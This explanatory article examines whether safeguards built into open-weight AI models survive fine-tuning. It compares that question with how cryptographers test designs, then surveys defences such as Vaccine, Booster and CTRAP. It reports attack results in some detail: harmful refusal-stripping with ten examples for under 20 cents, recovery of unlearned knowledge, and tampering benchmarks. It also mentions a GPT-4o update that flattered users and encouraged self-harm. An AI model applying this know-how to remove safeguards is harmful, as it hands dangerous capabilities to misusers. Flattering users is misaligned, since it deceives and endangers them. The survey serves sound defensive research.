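# Testing whether safeguards in open-weight AI models survive fine-tuning: lessons from computer security and cryptography

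## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and built-in safeguards

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most are not open source in the strict sense because their developers publish the parameters but withhold the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a programming interface.

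Developers train most language models to decline dangerous requests. Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further until it stops declining. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive this retraining, and other researchers have tried to break them. Computer security and cryptography have a much longer record of judging whether defences work, so their methods are the obvious source for a standard of proof.

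### Weights, gradients and LoRA

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The numbers inside the function are its parameters, usually called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The weights contain everything the model has learned, including its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain questions, so a person who can change the weights can change either.

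Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, typically pairs of a prompt and a desired response. It proceeds in small steps. In each step the training program runs a handful of examples through the model and computes the loss, a single number that is high when the model finds the desired responses improbable. For prompts $x_i$ and desired responses $y_i$, with $\theta$ standing for all the weights together, the loss is

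$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A response to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 100 adds about 4.6 to the loss, and one with a probability of 1 in 2 adds about 0.7. The program then computes the gradient, $\nabla L$, which records for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally it moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

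$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate. If it is very small, the model hardly changes. If it is too large, the steps overshoot and can ruin the model. Common training software refines this rule in various ways but keeps its basic form. The arithmetic is the same whatever the examples contain. A hospital can use this method to teach a model to write medical notes. Using it to remove a safeguard, or to restore a capability that the developer suppressed, is called adversarial fine-tuning.

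Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model and produces a new file as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. The weights of a model sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes an original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product serves as a correction:

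$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, holds about 151 million numbers. With $r = 4$, the two thin matrices together hold about 98,000. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unaltered model. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Their results matched or beat full fine-tuning on their test tasks. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and have an ordinary model again. These savings have made fine-tuning affordable for small laboratories, hobbyists and attackers.

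### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Developers also use fine-tuning to build safeguards into a model. In refusal training, they fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers as a reward signal. Refusal training changes how the model responds to requests but leaves its underlying knowledge largely intact.

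Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts on a dangerous subject and a "retain set" of material the model should keep, then trains the model to lose its competence on the forget set while keeping it on the retain set. This sacrifices some legitimate uses, since a model that has lost much of its knowledge of virology is less helpful to virologists. The removal is also often incomplete. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that models often keep the supposedly unlearned information in a form that is easy to recover.

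Both are weight-level safeguards, meaning protections that lie in the parameters. Companies with closed models can also screen what users type and what the model answers, check who their customers are, keep logs and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. These safeguards are software or human work outside the model. A person who downloads the weights decides what other software to run with them, and can leave out any filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, still think filters are worth releasing alongside open weights, presumably because many deployers want them, but call them trivial to disable. Monitoring fails because the model runs on machines the developer cannot see. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the developer can then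 neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace a case of misuse to its source. The weights are therefore one of the few places where a safeguard could still work against a hostile user.

### The early evidence on refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that refusal training does little to protect a model against fine-tuning. They tested the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's interface. They fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, then gave it 330 new harmful instructions covering 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that received a 5. Ten examples raised that rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a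 cost of less than 20 cents, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. With 100 examples, Llama's rate reached 80.0%.

The same team also fine-tuned the models on popular, harmless datasets. On Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The rate rose less than it did with harmful examples, but it rose with every dataset they tried. They suggested that the model may forget its safety training as new training overwrites it, or that practice in being helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse. They did not settle on either explanation, but concluded that refusal training had made relatively shallow changes to the model.

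Later models have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, including members of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, to nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added special defences. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while largely preserving general ability. The models were small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the review by Casper and colleagues also found that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone state-of-the-art safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and a practical defence can at best make the work onerous.

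### Durability against accident and against attack

The term "durable" roughly expresses this hope. Qi and colleagues (2025) call a safeguard durable if modifying the model's weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. In practice, the second condition is usually the relevant one, and it is a matter of degree. A safeguard could be durable against someone with an afternoon and a rented computer but useless against a well-funded group.

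They also distinguish two problems that a claim of durability can confuse. The first is average-case safety, or whether an ordinary user who fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose removes the safeguard by accident and unknowingly deploys a less safe model. The Alpaca result concerns this problem. The second is worst-case security, or whether any adversary can remove the safeguard on purpose, which the result with ten harmful examples addresses.

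The difference is easy to state in symbols. Let $a$ be one way of modifying the weights and $H(a)$ the harmfulness of the model afterwards. Average-case safety concerns the mean of $H(a)$ over the modifications that ordinary users make. Worst-case security concerns the maximum,

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H(a),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every modification within the attacker's reach. Suppose a safeguard survives 99 fine-tuning runs out of 100. Its average is excellent, and it has failed as security, because the attacker keeps the hundredth model and throws the others away. One success can also serve many people: as Tse and colleagues observe, whoever has made a maliciously fine-tuned version can pass it on, and its later users need no skill in training at all.

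The mean is also easier to measure than the maximum. A tester can estimate the mean by sampling typical uses, but the set of possible attacks is huge and open-ended, so the worst attack found so far shows only that the true maximum is at least that bad. Protection against accidents is still worth having, and Qi and colleagues (2025) count it as progress if the developer says plainly which of the two problems the safeguard addresses.

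### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers score these experiments with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with fixed grading rules. They need different benchmarks for knowledge than for willingness.

Researchers usually measure dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test with parts on biological, chemical and computer security. The biological part is called WMDP-Bio. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. A developer who has used unlearning to remove the knowledge hopes for a score near that level, and an attacker tries to restore the original score. WMDP is a proxy because it tests expert-level knowledge in hazardous fields and does not directly measure the ability to guide a person through a dangerous project. A score of 25% also does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model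 may fail to produce the correct letter and yet give the correct answer in its own words.

BeaverTails and StrongREJECT measure a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. In tests that use BeaverTails, the model answers harmful questions, a classifier scores each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers report the average. StrongREJECT scores also run from 0 to 1, but they are not interchangeable with BeaverTails scores, because StrongREJECT's automated grader considers how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model complied. A vague or useless answer therefore scores lower than detailed help. Even benchmarks with similar aims agree only loosely. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in StrongREJECT scores after tampering correlated at 0.71 with increases on one other safety benchmark and at only 0.54 with increases on another.

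These numbers mean little without a measure of the model's general ability. Researchers commonly use MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Crude fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason. Such a model may score high on harmfulness even though its instructions would be of little use. Hossain and colleagues obtained models like this when they dropped their requirement that general ability survive. Their main results therefore count only attacks that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value, so a model that began at 40% had to keep at least 36%.

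Measuring general ability also keeps a defence from looking better than it is. A model that produces gibberish scores about 25% on WMDP-Bio and close to 0 on StrongREJECT, so it appears perfectly safe on both. Only the drop in general ability shows that the developer has made the model useless as well as safe. MMLU-Pro is a fair stand-in for general ability, because in the *TamperBench* experiments a drop of 10% or more on it went with a similar drop on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions in 79 to 89% of cases. However, it cannot show whether a model has kept the skills needed for a particular misuse.

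### The order of moves

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released that August, which users of the hosting site Hugging Face were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies. A hosting site can delete its own copy of a model, which deters casual users but doesn't affect files that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one.

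The developer can act only before release, while the attacker then chooses the data, the training method, how long to train and how often to start again after a failure. The attacker works in private on their own copy, so the developer can't detect the attempts or suspend an account. If the developer has published how the safeguard works, the attacker can read that first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every action before release more important. A company that serves a closed model can repair its defences soon after an attack succeeds, but the safeguard in a released open-weight model can't be updated in copies people already have, and it will face new attack methods for as long as anyone keeps one.

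## How a cryptographic design earns trust

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker can read the design. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a field cipher, one of which was that the system should need no secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. The modern form of this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system must stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key, a short random value that the user can change at will.

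The main reason is that designs leak. People who build, sell or repair a device can reveal how it works, an enemy can capture one, and anyone with a copy of a program can take it apart. The makers of MIFARE Classic, a chip card used for public transport and building access, kept its cipher secret for more than a decade. By 2008 researchers had reconstructed it, partly from microscope photographs of the chip, and they soon learned to recover a card's keys in seconds.

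A leaked key is also much easier to recover from than a leaked design. The user can generate a new key instantly, but if the security depended on hiding the design, the owner has to replace every device. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish, and some intelligence agencies still keep their ciphers secret. But publishing lets outsiders look for mistakes, and a designer who already expects the enemy to learn the design loses little by publishing it.

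### A security game

"The message stays secret" is too vague a goal to test. An encrypted message might hide its text and still reveal that it is the same as yesterday's. Cryptographers therefore write the goal as a game between a challenger, who holds the key, and an attacker, who can use any algorithm at all. The standard game for encryption is called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, "plaintext" being the message before encryption. It runs as follows:

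1. The challenger picks a key at random and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages they like and receives the encryption of each.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
4. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose $b$, which is 0 or 1, and returns the encryption of $m_b$.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, including those of $m_0$ and $m_1$, and then announces a guess $b'$.

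An attacker who ignores everything and guesses will be right half the time. The advantage of an attacker $A$ measures how far $A$ departs from that:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = \left| \, 2\Pr[b' = b] - 1 \, \right|.$$

Someone who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5, and someone who is always right has an advantage of 1.

This test is demanding because the attacker can choose any $m_0$ and $m_1$. If the encryption revealed anything about a message, such as whether it contained a certain name, the attacker could pick two messages that differ in that respect and win. Any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way also fails, because the attacker can ask for the encryption of $m_0$ in advance, compare it with the challenger's reply and win every time. Sound schemes therefore mix fresh randomness into each encryption.

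The game lets the attacker choose messages, which real attackers have managed to do. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages stood for Midway. They had the base on Midway announce in plain language that it was short of fresh water, and soon read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. A scheme that withstands an attacker with this power also withstands attackers who lack it. The game also makes a security claim easy to refute, because a single algorithm that wins clearly more than half the time is enough.

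### Concrete security and bits

Given unlimited time, an attacker can try every key, so a claim of security needs a limit on effort. Concrete security states the limit in numbers. A scheme is $(t, \varepsilon)$-secure if

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every attacker } A \text{ that runs in time at most } t.$$

Cryptographers often summarize this as a security level. A scheme has $n$ bits of security if the best attack takes about $2^n$ operations. An attack that takes $t$ operations and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ is counted as taking $t/\varepsilon$ operations.

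AES-128, a version of the encryption standard that protects most internet traffic, has a 128-bit key and therefore $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible keys. Suppose an attacker could test $10^{18}$ of them a second. Testing them all would take

$$\frac{3.4 \times 10^{38}}{10^{18} \text{ per second}} = 3.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ seconds} \approx 10^{13} \text{ years},$$

which is several hundred times the age of the universe. An attacker who gave up after a year would have had about one chance in ten trillion of finding the key.

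The calculation holds only for an attacker who tries keys one by one. A cleverer method could take less work, so in practice the security level is based on the best attack anyone has found. Cryptanalysts, who try to break ciphers, keep it up to date by attacking weakened versions. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and they have long studied a version with 7. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made the best previous attack on 7 rounds between 200 and 800 times faster, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits. The attack needs the encryptions of $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker, which nobody could ever collect, and it does not work on the full cipher. It still helps users judge how much margin the other three rounds provide.

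Concrete figures also prevent misunderstandings about theoretical results, which often describe how the computation an attack needs grows as keys become very large. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to resist quantum computers. As the size of a certain component grows, the algorithm becomes faster than any earlier method. *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 21 independent cryptographers calculated that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components of a fixed size, so they never reach the sizes at which the new algorithm would help an attacker. The algorithm has reduced long-term confidence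 in the underlying mathematics, but it hasn't made any deployed system easier to break.

### What a reduction proves

The definition of $(t, \varepsilon)$-security covers every possible attacker, including those with methods nobody has thought of, so testing can't establish that a cipher meets it. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a cipher called the one-time pad is secure against attackers with unlimited time, but its key must be as long as all the messages it protects combined. A general proof of security for practical ciphers with short keys would also show that P differs from NP, which is a major open problem in mathematics.

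Cryptographers therefore prove that if nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem, nobody can win the game against the scheme. They choose a problem that they believe to be hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, and show how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a method for solving the problem. This argument is called a reduction.

The conversion usually has a price. Suppose it turns an attacker with running time $t$ and advantage $\varepsilon$ into an algorithm that solves the hard problem in about the same time, but with success probability of only $\varepsilon / q$, where $q$ is the number of messages the attacker has seen. If the problem has 128 bits of security, then

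$$\frac{t}{\varepsilon / q} \ge 2^{128}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{t}{\varepsilon} \ge \frac{2^{128}}{q}.$$

With $q = 2^{40}$, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than $2^{88}$ operations. An attack that takes $2^{88}$ operations may not exist, but the proof no longer rules it out. Cryptographers call a reduction tight when this loss is small.

A reduction also assumes that the problem is hard, and it covers only the powers that the game gives the attacker. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt web traffic by sending a server altered messages and watching which ones it rejected as malformed. The attacker in the chosen-plaintext game has no way to learn anything from decryption, so a proof in that game could not have ruled out this attack. Cryptographers now use a stronger game in which the attacker can learn from decryption.

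Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians known for their work on elliptic-curve cryptography, objected to calling these results proofs of security. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they argued that the phrase leads users to expect a guarantee when the result is only conditional and often relies on a loose reduction that designers ignore when they choose key sizes. They also pointed to faulty proofs. In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, with a security proof, and industry adopted it. In 2001, Victor Shoup found that the proof did not establish the strong form of security that people had attributed to it.

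Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) by defending rigorous definitions and proofs. The history of OAEP partly supports him. Shoup could find the gap because Bellare and Rogaway had stated their claim precisely, and within months other researchers proved that OAEP is secure with RSA, though with a looser reduction. An informal argument would have been harder to check and repair. But Koblitz and Menezes were right that readers who see the word "proof" may overlook the assumption, which is usually where the remaining risk lies.

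Well-established assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Researchers used it for a quarter of a century to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard" are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to think the problem is hard. Everyday encryption did not depend on this hypothesis, but it does depend on others that nobody has proved.

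### Competitions among rivals

Security proofs rest on assumptions, so cryptographers also want evidence that capable people have tried to break a design and failed. Public competitions can produce that evidence. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals from around the world for a new encryption standard. It accepted 15 designs in 1998, narrowed them to five finalists, and in 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year.

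Entrants in the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) competition had to publish their designs in full, and every team had a motive to break the others' work. When Deutsche Telekom presented its cipher MAGENTA at the first AES conference, a group that included designers of the rival ciphers Twofish and Serpent found an attack before the conference ended. An author who tests only their own design has less motive to find flaws and tends to overlook the same ones they missed while designing it.

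NIST used the same method to find replacements for the public-key systems that a large quantum computer would break. Public-key systems let people who have never met agree on a key or check each other's signatures. The competition opened in 2016 and led to the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards in 2024. Another contest, for digital signatures, began in 2023 with 40 candidates. NIST explicitly asks people to attack theDESIGNS it is considering. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged readers of NIST's public forum to try to break the remaining candidates and to look for errors in their specifications and security proofs.

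The most useful way to check this practice is to look at designs that passed several rounds of review and then failed. SIKE and HAWK are the clearest recent cases.

### SIKE

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel. It developed from a design that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, and it entered NIST's competition in 2017. To break it, an attacker had to find a secret isogeny, a certain kind of map between two elliptic curves. Reviewers liked SIKE's unusually small keys, and in early July 2022, after three rounds, NIST kept it in the competition for further study.

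Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered the key of the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. The largest version took less than a day. Larger keys could not make the scheme secure because the attack's running time grew too slowly with key size.

To make the key exchange work, each user had to publish where the secret map sent certain points on the curve, and this extra information created the weakness. Castryck and Decru combined those points with a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997 for reasons unrelated to cryptography. Without the points, finding an isogeny still appears to be hard. SIKE had a security proof too, but the proof assumed that the problem stayed hard even when the attacker had the points.

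In 2017, Christophe Petit gave reviewers some warning by showing that the same extra points made variants of the scheme with unusual settings easier to break. For five years nobody managed to extend this result to SIKE itself, and many people took that as a sign that SIKE was strong. The mathematics needed to extend it had already been published in a field that few cryptographers knew well.

### HAWK

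HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way for a recipient to check who signed a message. Its designers entered it in the newer contest in June 2023. NIST reduced the field to 14 candidates in October 2024 and to nine in May 2026. HAWK was the only one of the nine that used lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's public key describes the ordinary grid of whole-number points after a secret rotation, in a form that makes the rotation hard to recover. Finding this rotation is called the lattice isomorphism problem.

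One of HAWK's assumptions had already failed. Its designers had reduced forgery to a purpose-built problem called omSVP, and in 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry of the lattice that made the problem easy to solve. The designers kept the scheme but changed the assumption. According to the team's website, *Hawk*, the revised definition counts a solution from this symmetry as a "trivial win", so it no longer refutes the assumption. The change was legitimate because the symmetry did not let anyone forge a signature, but the proof now rested on an assumption that the designers had adjusted to fit a known attack.

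van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, examined the revised version. They thought it plausible that no further easy symmetry would defeat it, provided that recovering a HAWK key was hard. They also proved that an attacker who knew any nontrivial symmetry of the underlying lattice could recover the key with at most about the square root of the previous effort, which would halve the bits of security. Ludo Pulles, himself one of HAWK's designers, presented the result at a NIST conference that September. Anyone who wanted to attack HAWK now knew what to look for.

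Two Anthropic researchers found it with Claude Mythos Preview. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows how to compute such a symmetry by searching a second lattice that anyone can construct from the public key, then applies the method of van Gent and Pulles to recover the key. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing, according to Anthropic, and the person who supervised it was not an expert in lattice cryptography. One of the model's agents rejected the central idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

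The attack reduced the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key from $2^{150}$ to $2^{108}$ for HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed versions, and from $2^{288}$ to $2^{182}$ for HAWK-1024. Breaking HAWK-512 would still take about ten million years at $10^{18}$ operations a second. But its designers had promised that it would be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which NIST puts at about $2^{143}$ operations, and the target for HAWK-1024 was $2^{272}$. Both versions had narrowly met their targets before the attack, which left them far short. Straznickas and Weis showed that the method worked in practice by recovering a key for HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers had offered as a challenge, in a few hours on one server.

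The team withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. Larger parameters would have restored the security level, but the scheme would have lost its main attractions, speed and compactness. Separately, HAWK's specification claimed guarantees beyond resistance to forgery and cited a published analysis in support. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) showed that this claim was false for HAWK exactly as specified, because the official verification procedure hardly checked whether a public key was valid and an attacker could register an invalid one.

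HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, but these had not exhausted even the existing methods of attack. The attack on HAWK required no new mathematics. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green stresses that the tools were well known and that someone had finally applied them thoroughly. HAWK's end can still be seen as a success, because the purpose of the contest is to find flaws before anyone relies on a scheme. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST's warning in May that HAWK still needed "a more complete understanding" of its "relatively novel security assumptions".

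### What years of failed attacks establish

Years without a successful attack show that certain people, using certain methods, did not find one. This makes simple flaws unlikely, and the effort required by the best attack so far gives newcomers a figure to beat. It doesn't put a lower limit on the effort a better attack would require, and calculating a probability from past failures requires further assumptions about who was trying and how.

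Trust in a design depends largely on how much skilled effort has gone into attacking it, and the design's age is a poor measure of that. Cryptanalysts have been attacking AES for a quarter of a century, and some have built careers on it, while a new scheme may have a few dozen serious readers. Green thinks that even RSA, which dates from the 1970s, has had too few people working on it for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He is more confident in symmetric ciphers such as AES because their designers can make them as messy as they like. Public-key schemes need a neat mathematical structure that gives the key's owner a shortcut, and an attacker may be able to exploit that structure too.

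A reputation for strength can also discourage people from looking for attacks. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, Claude ended its early runs by concluding that the most-studied block cipher in existence had no easy weaknesses left to find. It found the faster attack on 7 rounds only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something new. Human experts make similar judgments about what to work on, so a lack of published attacks may partly reflect a lack of attempts.

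Long use does not remove the doubt either. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Until then, the affected systems had a long public record of surviving attack. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed". They are withholding the details and see no immediate threat to the public. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, understands that there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system.

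Shafi Goldwasser, who helped found the modern theory of cryptography, concludes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and to change in response to discoveries. Cryptographers can accept unproven assumptions partly because they can replace an algorithm when its assumption fails. The US National Security Agency made the same point on 2 December, when it urged a faster move to quantum-resistant systems. Its advice treated the ability to replace an algorithm as at least as important as the algorithm's strength (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

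Replacing a cryptographic algorithm is slow and expensive, but browser makers can force it. On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use one widespread signature algorithm, and websites that depend on those keys will have to obtain new certificates or their visitors will see a full-page warning. Replacing an encryption algorithm doesn't protect traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded, which can still be decrypted once the old algorithm is broken. Similarly, if an open-weight model's safeguards are broken, its developer cannot replace them in copies that people have already downloaded.

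## How weight-level safeguards try to resist fine-tuning

An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model needs it to comply with harmful requests and to stay capable enough for its answers to be useful. The designer of a weight-level safeguard can try to prevent either one, but gets only one attempt and has to decide in advance which to prevent.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen methods and sorted them into two strategies. Twelve are meant to stop the attacker's training from teaching the model harmful behaviour, which they call anchoring. The other three let the training proceed but are meant to make it ruin the model's general ability, which they call self-destruction. Almost all fifteen consist of an extra round of training before release and differ mainly in the loss that this training minimizes.

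### Four kinds of loss

Three quantities appear throughout. The harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the model's average prediction loss on harmful prompts paired with compliant answers, so it is low when the model readily gives those answers. The safety loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful prompts, and the capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low when it does well on ordinary tasks. The attacker wants to lower $\mathcal{L}_h$ without raising $\mathcal{L}_c$. In the scheme of Zloczower and colleagues, every defence starts from an alignment loss,

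$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_s(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_c(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ again stands for all the weights. Minimizing this loss alone gives a model that refuses and is useful, but does nothing to keep it that way. The designers add something to it in one of four ways.

**Stability under bounded perturbation.** The developer trains the model to stay safe when something disturbs it slightly:

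$$\lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is a disturbance, $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the developer considers, usually all those below a certain size, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra emphasis general capability gets. The training program searches for the worst disturbance in $\Delta$ and adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it.

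Vaccine applies the disturbance to the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next. The first pass of each training step finds the disturbance that most increases the loss on safety examples, and the second trains the model with that disturbance in place. The designers expected harmful fine-tuning to shift the activations in a similar way. *Vaccine* (2024) presents the method as the first defence against harmful fine-tuning. The method is for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, and the paper claims that it significantly reduces harmfulness with negligible loss of performance on the customers' tasks. Disturbing every layer takes a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) disturbs only some layers.

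VAA disturbs the weights instead, and focuses on the safety examples that a model forgets most easily. SAM-unlearning applies a similar method to unlearning. LoX needs no further training. It measures how safety training changed the weights and pushes them further in the main directions of that change. AntiDote uses a second network to generate harmful LoRA patches, and trains the model to prefer safe answers while they are attached. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under this heading in their tables but discuss it with the methods that simulate an attack, and it could reasonably go in either group.

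**Removal of harmful information.** The developer tries to erase what an attacker would build on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h) - \beta \mathcal{L}_h(\theta).$$

$\mathcal{D}_h$ is a collection of harmful examples, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ measures how much useful structure remains in the model's activations on those examples. The positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each term. Because of the minus sign, training raises the harmful loss. RepNoise works this way, as does the first stage of KT-IPA, which maps activations on harmful inputs to random targets.

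**Simulated attack.** The developer rehearses the attack and penalizes a bad outcome:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h).$$

$\theta'$ stands for the weights after a short simulated attack on $\mathcal{D}_h$, and $R$ is a penalty on whatever the developer does not want to find there. In Booster, the simulated attack is a single step and the penalty is the amount by which it reduces the harmful loss. If the step has length $\rho$, then for small $\rho$

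$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h(\theta') \approx \rho \, \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) \rVert,$$

so Booster in effect shrinks the harmful gradient, leaving the attacker's training with little to follow. Antibody combines a similar penalty with training that preserves a refusal after the step. MLAC, TAR and the second stage of KT-IPA also train against simulated attackers.

The same formula can be used to make a model break down under harmful fine-tuning. CTRAP simulates one harmful fine-tuning step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error word. Its designers hope that a real attacker's updates will push the model towards that collapse.

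**Coupling of harmful to benign performance.** The developer ties the two kinds of learning together without simulating an attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h, \mathcal{D}_c) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ contains ordinary tasks and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ is low when progress on $\mathcal{D}_h$ would damage performance on $\mathcal{D}_c$. SEAM does this through the gradients. SDD does it through the training data, by teaching the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent, high-quality text about something unrelated. An attacker then has to undo that habit, and the designers intend the undoing to damage the model's ability to follow instructions in general.

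| Kind of loss | Blocks harmful learning | Destroys general capability |
|---|---|---|
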